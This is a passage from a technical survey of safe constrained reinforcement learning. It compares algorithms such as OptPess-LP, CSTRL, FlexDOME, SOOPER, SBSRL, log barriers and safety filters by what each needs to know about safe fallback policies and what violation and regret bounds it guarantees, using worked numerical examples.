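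They set the gains K_P and K_I to 0.0001, which may explain part of this. At that K_I, an agent has to exceed its budget by a total of about 10,000 before the multiplier reaches 1, which may be too slow for the tighter budget. Belouadah and colleagues also ran PID control on PointGoal with a budget of 25, using the same software library. Their agent had a cost of 25.1 and a return of 6.4, about a quarter of the return that Spoor and colleagues report.

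The fixed multipliers did no better at meeting the budget, even though Spoor and colleagues chose them after seeing the sweep results. Half of them led to costs over the budget. On PointCircle, the policy trained with the chosen multiplier had a cost of less than a fifth of the budget of 25, perhaps because the cost there jumps as the multiplier changes, as it does in the two-action example. An engineer who finds a good multiplier on one run therefore still has to measure the cost of the finished policy.

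## Can every policy tried during learning be safe if no safe policy is known?

A multiplier that starts too low rises only after the agent has exceeded its budget, so training with a learned multiplier usually includes some unsafe policies. No algorithm can rule out unsafe policies if the agent starts with no knowledge. Suppose the agent in the two-action example doesn't know which action is harmful. If it plays the first action with probability p, its expected cost is p if that action is harmful and 1 − p if the other one is. One of these is at least 0.5, so with a budget of 0.3, any policy the agent tries in its first episode exceeds the budget by at least 0.2 in one of the two cases.

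An agent therefore has to know something in advance to be safe from the first episode. Theorists have worked out how little it needs to know, and how much harm it does if it has to learn the rest.

### Two ways to add up violations

The two measures of total violation introduced earlier can be called net violation, which lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, and excess violation, which does not:

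$$V_{\text{net}}=\max\Big(0,\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_c(\pi_n)-d\big)\Big),\qquad V_{\text{excess}}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\,J_c(\pi_n)-d\big).$$

The earlier agent, which played A in three episodes and B in seven, had a net violation of zero and an excess violation of 2.1. If it repeats this pattern for 10,000 episodes, the net violation is still zero, but the excess violation reaches 2,100. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* that the net violation can be zero while the excess grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The excess cannot stay at zero while the net violation grows, because the net violation is never larger than the excess.

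Net violation is a reasonable measure for money or energy, where savings in one week can offset overspending in another, but a poor one for injuries. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe errors may do harm that later caution cannot undo.

A low total excess violation doesn't rule out bad episodes. A total of 100 over 10,000 episodes could mean an excess of 0.01 in every episode, or 0.5 in 200 of them. Only a total of zero means every policy was within budget.

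### What a known safe policy allows

An agent that knows one strictly safe policy can use it to pay for experiments. At the start of each episode, it chooses at random between this fallback policy and an untested one, and follows its choice to the end. If the fallback costs f and the untested policy costs at most u, the agent stays within budget d as long as it chooses the untested policy with probability at most

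$$q=\frac{d-f}{u-f}.$$

In the two-action example, with B as the fallback, this lets the agent run the untested policy 30% of the time, as calculated earlier. Once the agent has enough data to be confident that the policy's cost is at most 0.5, it can run the policy 60% of the time. When the upper limit on the cost falls to 0.3, the agent no longer needs the fallback.

Longer tasks allow much less experimentation at first. If a task has 100 steps with a cost of up to 1 per step, the budget is 5 and the fallback policy has a cost of 2, the agent can run an untested policy in only 3% of episodes.

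### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

The agent still has to decide which policies to test. If it trusted its estimates, it might abandon a good action after a few unlucky results, or adopt a dangerous one after a few lucky results. In 2021, Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, introduced OptPess-LP, which deals with both problems by being optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs. The agent knows a fallback policy and its cost, and does the following in each episode:

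1. It estimates the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all earlier episodes. Each estimate has a margin of error that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to that state and action.
2. It raises every reward estimate by a multiple of the margin of error, and every cost estimate by another multiple.
3. It calculates what the fallback would cost under the raised estimates. If the answer is not yet below the midpoint between the fallback's true cost and the budget, it runs the fallback.
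4. Otherwise, it solves a linear programme to find the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is within budget, and runs that policy.

The agent estimates both the reward and the harm of a rarely tried action as higher than it would from the data alone. The higher reward estimate gives the agent a reason to try the action, and the higher harm estimate limits how often it can do so.

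Pessimism can exclude the optimal policy for a long time, because that policy often uses the whole budget and any increase in its estimated cost puts it over the limit. A mixture of the optimal policy and the fallback still stays under the limit, but it earns less reward than the optimal policy. OptPess-LP therefore makes the reward bonus large enough to cover the difference. The bonus has to be larger when the fallback's cost is close to the budget, since the mixture then contains less of the optimal policy. The proof uses the optimal policy to construct this mixture, but the agent doesn't need to know it.

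With high probability, every policy that OptPess-LP runs is within budget, and its regret after N episodes is at most on the order of

$$\frac{H^3\sqrt{S^3AN}}{d-f}$$

plus a term that barely grows with N. Four times as many episodes therefore double the total loss and halve the average loss per episode. Halving the fallback's margin doubles the main term.

The constants in the proof are very large. For a task with 20 states, five actions, ten steps, a margin of 1, a billion planned episodes and a 5% chance of failure, an agent using the published formulas would stay on its fallback for almost 600 million episodes, even if the fallback visits the same states every time. An engineer would have to use much smaller margins of error, which the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover.

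DOPE, which Bura, Hasanzade Zonuzy and colleagues published in 2022, stands for "doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration". It is doubly optimistic because it adds a bonus to rewards and plans with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data, but it remains pessimistic about cost. Its regret bound grows in proportion to S, the number of states, instead of S^1.5, which makes the bound ten times smaller for a task with 100 states. DOPE, too, has zero constraint violation and needs a fallback policy.

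A fallback with a small margin slows all these methods down, even if much safer policies exist. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, therefore have the agent look for a better fallback first. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, uses the original fallback to stay within budget while it searches for policies with a large margin, reaching a margin of at least half the safety gap. If the original margin is 0.03 and the safety gap is 0.3, the regret bound after a million episodes is about 3,400, ignoring constants, compared with 33,000 for a method that keeps the original fallback. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can do better, apart from constants and logarithms.

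### Removing the knowledge in stages

Li and colleagues show what happens as the agent knows less about its fallback. Their algorithm, CSTRL, can balance several rewards, such as speed and energy use, but its safety mechanism works the same way with a single reward.

If the agent knows a strictly safe policy and its cost, CSTRL has zero violation with high probability. It chooses policies to test less cautiously than OptPess-LP, lowering its cost estimates during the search, so a candidate may well be unsafe. It then calculates the highest cost the candidate could plausibly have and mixes in enough of the known safe policy to stay within budget. In the first episode of the two-action example, it runs the safe policy 70% of the time. CSTRL can therefore learn about other policies from the start, whereas OptPess-LP begins with a long period on the safe policy alone.

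CSTRL returns the average of the occupancy measures of all the policies it ran, which is safe because each of those policies was safe. Li and colleagues describe the result as a single policy. The agent can't calculate that policy exactly because it doesn't know the true transition probabilities, but it can get the same expected reward and cost by picking one of the stored policies at random for each episode.

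If the agent knows the safe policy but not its cost, it can measure the cost by running the policy repeatedly. It stops when the average cost is below the budget by three times the margin of error, and then uses a cautious upper estimate. In the two-action example, with 10,000 planned episodes and a 5% chance of failure, the agent would play B 680 times and conclude that B costs at most 0.1. It could then run an untested policy 22% of the time instead of 30%. Violation is still zero because B is safe, but the agent collects no reward in those 680 episodes.

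If the agent knows only that a strictly safe policy exists, it has to search for one, and some of the policies it tries may be unsafe. The search ignores reward and uses two learning algorithms. One chooses policies to reduce a weighted sum of the costs, and the other shifts the weights towards whichever budget the agent is doing worst on. With a single budget, only the first is needed. After each episode, the agent adds up how far its costs have been below each budget, counting any excess as negative. It stops when every total exceeds a threshold that grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

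This rule works because the totals eventually grow in proportion to the number of episodes and overtake the threshold. If the agent played B throughout and the threshold were 10√n, the search would take about 1,100 episodes. With a safety gap of 0.03 instead of 0.3, it would take about 110,000. If no strictly safe policy existed, the search might never end.

The new fallback is a random choice among all the policies tried during the search. Some may be unsafe, but their average cost is below the budget. The agent also gets a cautious estimate of the margin, then runs CSTRL as before. With high probability, every later policy is safe, so the excess violation stops growing. An agent without a known safe policy can't avoid some violation, so a constant total is the best kind of guarantee it can get.

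The constant may be large. Li and colleagues limit the length of the search but not the harm in any one episode, and the proof assumes that every episode of the search could incur the maximum cost. The search can take on the order of H⁴S²A/ζ² episodes, which is 20 million for 20 states, five actions, ten steps and a safety gap of 1, before including constants and logarithms.

### Decaying safety margins

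An agent can also avoid a separate search by aiming for a tighter budget than the real one and relaxing it as its estimates improve. OptPess-PrimalDual, a second algorithm from the OptPess-LP paper, tightens the budget by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the episode number. It needs to know the cost of a safe policy, but not the policy itself. The tighter budget may be impossible to meet early on, so the algorithm uses a multiplier, which works even then.

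The errors in the algorithm's estimates add up to about √N over N episodes. Tightening the safety constraint by about the same total amount offsets them, so the net violation does not grow with N. But net violation lets cautious episodes make up for unsafe ones, so the total violation in the unsafe episodes alone may still grow.

Zuo and colleagues make the margin cover the error in each episode separately. For example, an error of 10/√n is larger than a margin of n^(−1/6) only for the first 1,000 episodes. An agent with this error and margin would exceed its budget only in those episodes, so its excess violation would then stop growing. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, also has to keep the policy from oscillating, since a large swing could use up the margin. It uses the same bonus for randomness and penalty on large multipliers as Ding and colleagues, but makes both fade at the same rate as the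 margin.

FlexDOME's excess violation is constant apart from logarithmic factors. However, its margin shrinks slowly, and the agent gives up reward for as long as the margin leaves part of the budget unused. The average loss over N episodes falls only as N^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for OptPess-LP.

FlexDOME also has a guarantee for its last iterate. With the margin and other settings held constant at suitable values, the current policy after about log(1/ε)/ε⁴ episodes is within budget, and its reward is within roughly ε of the optimum. Halving ε takes at least 16 times as many episodes. FlexDOME therefore produces a single policy to deploy and, unlike CSTRL, doesn't need to store all the earlier ones.

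FlexDOME does not need a known safe policy, but its range for the multiplier depends on the safety gap, so an engineer has to supply a lower bound on the gap. Its theorem also does not guarantee safety in the early episodes, when the margin may be too large for any policy to meet.

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps. Its violation stayed close to zero, while two other multiplier methods oscillated and kept accumulating excess violations. One of those methods, UOpt-RPGPD, had slightly lower regret when the budget was fixed. The researchers multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 in these tests. The full margin would start above 40 if the constant in its formula that depends on problem size is at least 1, yet no policy's total can exceed 5 in these tasks. The experiments therefore support using a shrinking margin, but not one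 of the size that the theorem requires.

### When no strictly safe policy exists

Suppose B has a cost of 0.3 instead of 0. Then the only policy within budget is to play B every time, and the safety gap is zero. The bounds above all divide by some margin, so they become infinite, and so does the usual bound on the optimal multiplier. A pessimistic agent could not act, because its upper estimate of B's cost would always be slightly above 0.3.

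*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) uses optimism about cost instead. Its algorithm, WC-OPS, lowers each cost estimate by its margin of error and allows every policy that then appears to be within budget. With high probability, this set always contains all the safe policies, and it shrinks towards them as data accumulates. Because WC-OPS has no multiplier to keep bounded, it doesn't need a strictly safe policy to do so.

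The agent keeps exceeding the budget, but by less and less. If the margin of error after n episodes is 1/√n, the agent can exceed the budget by about that much in episode n. The total over N episodes is then about 2√N, or 200 after 10,000 episodes and 2,000 after a million. Stradi and colleagues prove that excess violation and regret both grow as √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. They note that OptCMDP, an algorithm from 2020, already achieved this rate for costs drawn from a fixed distribution.

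WC-OPS can also handle costs that change arbitrarily between episodes, although no algorithm can then keep both regret and violation low in general. Its net violation still grows as √N, but it is guaranteed only ρ/(1 + ρ) of the reward of the best unconstrained policy, where ρ is the margin that the safest policy keeps at every step, even in the worst episode. For ρ = 0.3, the guarantee is 23% of that reward.

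The table summarises what each method needs to know and what it guarantees, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | What the agent must know | Violation over N episodes | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP and DOPE | A strictly safe policy and its cost | Zero | 1/√N |
| CSTRL, cost unknown | A strictly safe policy | Zero | 1/√N |
| CSTRL, policy unknown | That a strictly safe policy exists | Constant excess | 1/√N |
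| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of some strictly safe policy | Constant net | 1/√N |
| FlexDOME | A lower bound on the safety gap | Nearly constant excess | 1/N^(1/6) |
| WC-OPS | Nothing about safe policies | Excess grows as √N | 1/√N |

### Why strict safety needs more data

The safety gap also affects how much data an agent needs to find a good final policy. The method from Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind OptPess-LP) needs about SAH³/ε² episodes for lenient safety, which allows an excess of ε, and about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict safety.

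In the lenient case, the algorithm loosens the budget by ε/2. This creates some room even when the safety gap is zero, so the gap doesn't appear in the formula. In the strict case, it tightens the budget by Δ = ζε/(2H), so estimation errors smaller than Δ cannot push the final policy over the real budget.

Tightening the budget reduces the reward by at most ε/2. Replacing a share Δ/ζ = ε/(2H) of the optimal policy with the safest policy lowers the cost enough to meet the tighter budget, and an episode can earn at most H. But the agent now has to estimate costs to within Δ instead of ε. The amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so replacing ε with Δ in the lenient formula gives SAH³/Δ², or 4SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

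For 20 states, five actions, ten steps and ε = 0.5, the lenient version needs about 400,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The strict version needs 40 million with a safety gap of 1, and 4 billion with a gap of 0.1. Liu and colleagues' algorithm takes the safety gap as an input. An engineer who does not know the gap can use a low estimate, but the algorithm then needs more data.

Even the strict guarantee relies on policies under budget to offset those over it, because the final policy is chosen at random from all the policies used in training and only their average has to be within budget.

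### Large state spaces

These results are for tabular problems, where the agent keeps separate statistics for every state and action. A robot arm with six joints, each with 100 possible positions, has a trillion states even if we ignore its speed, and it could never visit most of them.

Zhou and colleagues replace the table with features that the agent learns. They assume that the probability of moving from one state to another is the product of two short lists of numbers, one for the current state and action, and one for the next state. The bounds then depend on the length of the lists instead of the number of states. But the agent has to take random actions to learn the features, and these can be unsafe even if the policy it returns is safe.

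If the random actions are counted, Zhou and colleagues' method for limiting excess violation has a bound that grows as N^(7/8), where N is the number of episodes. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 178,000 after a million episodes, or 0.18 per episode, where the total for an episode is at most 1. Zhou and colleagues state that their guarantees do not imply safety in each episode. Linear methods with known features can have zero violation, but they also need to know some safe actions or a safe policy.

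### Is a safe policy usually available?

Since zero violation requires a known safe policy, how useful these methods are in practice depends on how often engineers have one. Li and colleagues write that a strictly safe policy is often available in practice, such as a rule-based driving controller that prioritizes avoiding collisions and keeps to strict speed limits. They don't report how often such a controller would stay within a given budget.

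The claim is most plausible where doing nothing is harmless. A robot arm can stay still, and a recommendation system can show nothing. It is less plausible for a walking robot, which may fall over if it stops moving, or for an anaesthesia controller, since withholding the drug also harms the patient. Simulated tasks don't always come with a safe policy either. In the tests described earlier, RL-SGF used a hand-built one for a navigation task, and the swimming robot that FOCOPS trained started above its speed limit.

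An existing controller may also not count as safe, because engineers often set a budget to improve on its performance. If a warehouse robot currently drops one parcel in 1,000 and the new budget is one in 2,000, the current policy exceeds the budget and is not a valid fallback.

When a cautious policy exists, someone has to show that it is safe enough. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller's crash rate is at most one per 10,000 trips would take about 30,000 trips without a crash. CSTRL's general-purpose test would need billions of trips, because it isn't designed for rare events. The result would also apply only to the test conditions, so a controller that passed on dry roads might not be safe on ice.

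Many machines have no safe policy until people build and test one. The policies that are easiest to verify are often the least useful for learning. For example, a robot arm that never moves has a large safety margin, but its data contains nothing about the movements that would earn a reward.

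## How does an agent get from a cautious policy to a near-optimal one?

Engineers who train robots often get a first safe policy from a simulator or from recordings of earlier runs. Such a policy tends to be slow because it has to allow for every way the simulator might be wrong. The tabular methods that start from a known safe policy cannot improve on it when positions and speeds vary continuously. The robot instead has to predict what will happen in states it has never visited, and depart from the cautious policy only where those predictions are reliable enough.

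### SOOPER

In each episode, SOOPER (Wendl et al., 2026) runs a new policy for as long as that looks safe, then switches to the fallback policy. It judges safety using a learned world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, with a margin of error for each prediction. Every model that stays within these margins counts as plausible. Before the first episode, the margins might come from a simulator and a limit on its error. After each episode, the agent refits the model and discards those that no longer fit, so the plausible set shrinks. The theory requires the true dynamics to stay in the set with high probability.

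The agent then needs to know what the fallback policy would cost in the worst plausible model. Finding that model is intractable, so SOOPER uses its best-guess model and adds a penalty at each step in proportion to the margin of error there. If the penalty's weight is large enough, the estimated cost is at least as high as the worst case. But the theoretical weight is about 5,900 for four state variables, γ = 0.99, noise of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a confidence factor of 2. An error margin of 0.001 at every step would then add 594 to the estimate, although no policy can cost more than 100. In the experiments, the weight is an ordinary hyperparameter.

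During an episode, the agent keeps a running tally of the costs it has already incurred. It takes the new policy's action a_t only if

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^t\,\bar Q(s_t,a_t)<d,$$

where Q̄ is the pessimistic cost of taking that action and following the fallback policy afterwards. Suppose the budget is 10 and a robot has used 4, ignoring discounting. If the next action followed by the fallback would cost at most 5, the total is 9 and the robot goes ahead. If the figure were 7, the fallback would take over for the rest of the episode.

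This allows far more experimentation than choosing between two policies at the start of an episode. In the earlier 100-step task, an agent making that choice could use an untested policy in only 3% of episodes. With a tally, the agent can start every episode with the new policy, provided the fallback would still fit the remaining budget from its current state.

The tally is also stricter than the budget requires. In the two-action example, one play of A costs 1, which exceeds the budget of 0.3, so SOOPER would always block A and earn no reward, even though playing A 30% of the time is within budget. The rule suits tasks where cost builds up gradually.

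### Planning with episodes that end early

SOOPER trains the new policy inside the learned model, where a crash does no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the tally would trigger the fallback policy, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the fallback would earn from that state. If the fallback would earn 20 from the entrance to a bend, and a slightly wider line would avoid the trigger and earn 35, the agent learns to take the wider line. With a final reward of 0, it would avoid triggers even where handing over is the best choice, and with a final reward of 50, it would trigger the fallback on purpose. Wendl and colleagues note that in SAILR, a 2021 method that also ends episodes when a backup policy steps in, the engineer has to choose the final reward.

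The planning problem has no budget, so the agent can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm without a Lagrange multiplier. The agent also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from those states narrow the margins of error and lower the cost estimates, so the new policy can run longer before the fallback takes over.

ActSafe, a 2025 method, separates the two jobs. It first explores without regard to reward and then looks for the best policy, so its guarantee covers only the policy at the end. SOOPER pursues reward throughout, and Wendl and colleagues prove that its regret over N episodes is at most on the order of

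$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where Γ is the most that the agent could learn about the dynamics from that much data. The average loss per episode tends to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7). This holds for very smooth dynamics, but may fail for rougher ones.

### What SOOPER assumes about the optimal policy

The safety theorem assumes a safe fallback policy and a plausible set that contains the truth. The regret theorem also assumes several facts about the optimal policy.

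One condition is strict feasibility, which requires the optimal policy's expected cost to be strictly below the budget. This is a strong condition because it can hold only if no unsafe policy earns more reward than the optimal one. If one did, mixing a little of it into the optimal policy would raise the reward and still fit the budget, as in the proof of strong duality. When strict feasibility does hold, removing the budget would not change which policy is best, so the budget matters only while the agent is learning.

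Wendl and colleagues allow the optimal cost to be arbitrarily close to the budget, and an engineer could compare SOOPER with the best policy for a slightly tighter budget. But the regret bound grows with the inverse square of the margin below the budget, so a margin ten times smaller makes the bound about 100 times larger. The margin must also hold after every possible history and for every action the optimal policy might take. The proof goes from an average margin to a margin for each history and action without a separate assumption. In the two-action example, a policy that plays A 29% of the time has an average margin of 0.01, but SOOPER blocks every play of A.

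The theorem also requires the optimal policy to be somewhat random, with a limit on the probability density of its actions. At the moment of handover, the agent needs to learn what the optimal policy's action would have done, but its data come from the fallback. The fallback therefore has to add random noise to its actions, so that it occasionally tries something close to what the optimal policy would do. This coverage condition becomes very demanding as the number of controls grows. The regret bound contains the square of a constant from the proof. If the controls range from −1 to 1, the fallback noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the density limit is 1, that constant is about 3,700 for one control and 14 million for two.

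Finally, the fallback policy must be at least as safe as the optimal policy from every state. Consider a delivery robot whose fallback is to stop. The fastest route crosses a railway line, and the optimal policy crosses between trains at no cost. But stopping on the rails incurs a cost of 1, which exceeds the budget of 0.3. Before the robot's first step onto the rails, SOOPER checks what would happen if the robot then stopped, so the robot never crosses. If the fallback were to clear the rails before stopping, the robot could cross. Wendl and colleagues explain that when the condition fails, SOOPER converges to the best policy it can reach safely with the given fallback, which may be worse than the optimal policy.

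The exploration bonus in the theorem depends on the optimal policy's margin and density limit, so an engineer who wanted the guarantee would have to supply bounds on both. In practice, the bonus is another setting to tune. When Wendl and colleagues varied it in a task where the agent swings up a pole on a moving cart, the agent explored too little when the bonus was small and lost reward when it was large.

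### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies in simulators with the wrong physics, then continued training under the correct physics. They used five simulated tasks with five random seeds each, and estimated cost from batches of 128 episodes. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five tasks. It earned at least as much reward as any competitor that also stayed within budget, among them SAILR, CRPO and a method with a learned multiplier. It remained safe when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although the theory assumes a simpler kind of noise. It also worked on the pole task when the agent saw only small greyscale images.

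The fallback policy helped the agent learn as well as stay safe. In one navigation task, the researchers made the goal harder to find by reducing its radius from 0.3 to 0.15. An agent that used the old policy as both its fallback and its starting point learned the new task. Agents that started from scratch did not converge within 200 episodes, even with the same fallback. An agent that started from the old policy but used a hand-written braking routine as its fallback stayed safe and learned more slowly.

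The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback policy came from a physics simulator. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback's reward and kept the measured cost within budget throughout training. In another test, the researchers trained the fallback on 25,000 recorded steps (roughly ten minutes of driving), and SOOPER again improved on it safely.

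The car and the simulated robots used a group of neural networks as their world model, and the disagreement between the networks was the margin of error. But the networks could all be wrong in the same way, and then the margin would be small and the cost estimate too low. Success on a few tasks cannot rule this out, and five runs provide little evidence about accidents that happen once in 10,000 episodes.

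### A chain of safe policies

SOOPER adds up uncertainty at every step of a predicted path, which can make its cost estimates much too high. Vignola and colleagues avoid this in Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL). Their agent draws several complete models at random from the plausible ones and accepts a policy only if its predicted cost in every sampled model is within a slightly tightened budget. The tightening allows for the difference between the real world and the closest sampled model.

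In theory, this requires sampling a model that is extremely close to the truth. For 100 steps, four state variables, noise of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, a tightening of 1 requires a model whose predictions are everywhere within 0.000005 of the truth. The number of samples needed to find such a model grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

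SBSRL explores by requiring the agent's policy to pass through enough uncertain states, without using an exploration bonus. Among the policies that it accepts as safe and that meet this requirement, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets the requirement, the choice is unaffected. Once no safe policy meets it, the agent has little left to learn, so it stops exploring and returns the best safe policy.

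On a pendulum swing-up task, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes on pure exploration. SBSRL stayed within budget in every episode of this task and the pole task, while an agent that checked only its average model did not. Vignola and colleagues also ran SBSRL on a race car, starting from recorded driving. Over three runs, it improved on the initial policy and stayed safe, while the version that relied on an average cost estimate had collisions with higher costs.

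The theorem guarantees a policy that is near-optimal only among those the agent can reach through a chain of safe policies. A continuous path of policies must connect the target to a policy known to be safe at the start, and every policy on the path must be below the budget by some margin.

A safe optimal policy can be out of reach for an agent that changes its policy gradually and has to stay safe throughout. Suppose a policy consists of one number, the speed of a motor, between 0 and 10, and the reward is a tenth of the speed. The motor shakes violently around speed 5, where the cost is 1. The cost falls linearly to 0 at speeds 4 and 6, and is 0 everywhere else. With a cost budget of 0.3, all speeds up to 4.3 are safe, and so are all speeds from 5.7 upwards. The optimal policy runs the motor at 10, with a cost of 0 and a reward of 1. But an engineer who starts at speed 2 and raises it gradually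 has to stop at 4.3 to stay within the budget, with a reward of 0.43.

As with the two routes around an obstacle, the gap arises because SBSRL considers only policies that do not randomise. An agent that could randomise might run the motor at speed 10 in 30% of episodes and at speed 2 in the rest. It would stay within the expected budget whatever the safety cost of speed 10, and could discover that this cost is zero. However, the engineer could not accept this risk if a single episode of violent shaking would destroy the motor.

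A good model can also get the agent across the gap. If measurements at low speeds were enough to predict that the shaking dies down above 6, speed 10 would be safe under every sampled model, and SBSRL could jump there directly. A chain of safe policies is sufficient for the theorem, but the agent may reach a near-optimal policy without one.

More data helps when the gap is shallow. If the cost at speed 5 peaked at 0.28, every speed would be within budget, but the chain's margin would be only 0.02. The theorem's accuracy ε has to be smaller than the margin, and the number of episodes grows at least as fast as 1/ε². Going from ε = 0.1 to 0.02 would therefore take at least 25 times as many episodes.

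### Log barriers

Adding the logarithmic barrier μ log(d − J_c(π)) to the reward requires a strictly safe start but no world model. The barrier alone does not keep every step safe. In the two-action example with μ = 0.01, an agent at p = 0.2 has a gradient of 1 − 0.01/0.1 = 0.9, so a step size of 0.2 would take it past the barrier to p = 0.38. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) therefore adapts the step size so that no step can use up the remaining budget. Its algorithm, LB-SGD, needs a limit on how sharply the cost function can curve. The paper proves that with high probability every policy the algorithm tries is safe.

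Noise slows progress when the agent has little unused budget. The barrier's push is μ divided by the unused budget. If the agent's measurement of the unused budget is off by up to 0.01, the estimated push is within about 11% of the correct value when the true budget left is 0.1, but it can be anywhere from two thirds to twice the correct value when only 0.02 is left.

When the agent can measure only noisy rewards and costs, the number of measurements it needs grows in proportion to D²/ε⁷ for general problems, where D is the number of policy parameters and ε is the error. Halving the error therefore takes 128 times as many measurements. For convex problems, Usmanova and colleagues estimate that safety alone multiplies the number of measurements by about 1/ε³ compared with methods that know the constraint in advance, or a factor of 1,000 at ε = 0.1.

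LB-SGD requires little computation per step and handles many parameters better than safe Bayesian optimisation, an older approach that fits a statistical model to the reward and cost. Safe Bayesian optimisation can find a global optimum, but it may need exponentially more data as parameters are added. LB-SGD is guaranteed only to approach a stationary point. In the motor example, it would settle just below 4.3.

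### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) proves that this protection need not reduce reward, contrary to what many engineers believe. The paper defines safety as zero probability of ever entering a failure state, such as a collision.

The proof depends on the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A car driving towards a wall leaves this set once it can no longer brake in time. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is in the set. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one.

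Suppose an agent trains with a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions alone. The agent treats the filter as part of the environment. Its executed behaviour is always safe, so it can't earn more than the best safe policy. It can earn as much, because the filter never changes that policy's actions. An agent that gets within ε of the highest reward possible with the filter is therefore also within ε of the best safe policy's reward, as long as the same filter stays in place after training.

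"Sufficiently permissive" thus means that the filter blocks no safe actions. Real filters usually block some. For example, a filter that keeps the centre of a robot at least 50 cm from any wall would close off an 80 cm doorway that the robot could pass through safely, and the agent would never learn the shorter route. Strictly speaking, the filter only has to allow the actions of one optimal policy. But nobody knows which actions those are, so to be sure of including them the engineer has to allow all safe actions, which requires knowing exactly which actions are dangerous.

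That knowledge is hard to get because, as Oh and colleagues write, the safe set can be calculated exactly only for systems with up to about six continuous state variables. Their test environment provides more than 40 observations, so they trained neural networks to approximate the set and supply a fallback policy. One filter relied on the network's estimate of whether each state was safe. A stricter one simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a known safe state, such as standing still.

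They tested both filters on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal between pillars and driving fast around a circle inside walls. With the stricter filter, the car had no violations in either task across five seeds, over 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second. The filter that relied on the network alone allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or an ordinary algorithm whose episodes ended at each violation. On the circle, the agent with the stricter filter also learned faster and earned more reward than the others, probably because it spent less time on attempts that ended at a wall. These counts cover only the driving policy's training, not the filter's earlier training, which also took place in the simulator.

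An earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020), showed that replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one can lose reward, which appears to contradict the theorem. Suppose only actions up to 6 are safe, and an agent estimates that action 9 is worth 10, action 6 is worth 3 and action 2 is worth 8. The agent proposes 9, the filter replaces it with 6, and the agent earns 3 instead of the 8 it could have earned from action 2.

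An agent that trains with the filter as part of its environment learns that proposing 9 earns a reward of only 3, so it switches to proposing 2. The agent loses reward when its estimates outside the safe range are wrong or don't account for the filter. Gros and colleagues recommend that the agent choose directly from the safe actions, picking the best one. For gradient-based methods, they derive a correction that removes the directions in which the filter blocks any change.

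Gradient methods can still have trouble even when the filter is perfect. If the filter turns every proposal above 6 into 6, all those proposals get the same reward, and an agent that proposes 9 has no gradient to follow back to 2. The theorem assumes a learning algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy in the filtered environment, which deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee.

### Learning from safe behaviour alone

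An agent could also use the cautious policy to collect all its data. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) does this for tasks where the agent must never enter an unsafe state, even during training. The method assumes that a behaviour policy π_b, derived from a hand-written controller or safe recordings, never leaves the safe states. The policy doesn't have to be close to optimal, but it must be random enough to try a variety of actions.

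From these data the agent learns Q(s,a), the long-run value of each action, and then forms a new policy by reweighting the old one:

$$\pi(a|s)\ \propto\ \tilde\pi_b(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

Here π̃_b is the behaviour policy with a little extra randomness, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty for moving away from π̃_b. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses a good action worth 1 about 20% of the time and a poor one worth 0 about 80% of the time. With β = 0.25, the new policy chooses the good action 93% of the time. If an unsafe action that the agent never tried has a value of 0 and a weight of 0.01 from the extra randomness, the new policy chooses it less than 0.1% of the time.

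The penalty discourages unfamiliar actions but does not forbid them. If a neural network wrongly estimated the unsafe action's value at 2, the new policy would choose that action about 72% of the time. Unlike an agent using SOOPER, this agent has no running tally or fallback policy to catch the mistake when it first uses the new policy.

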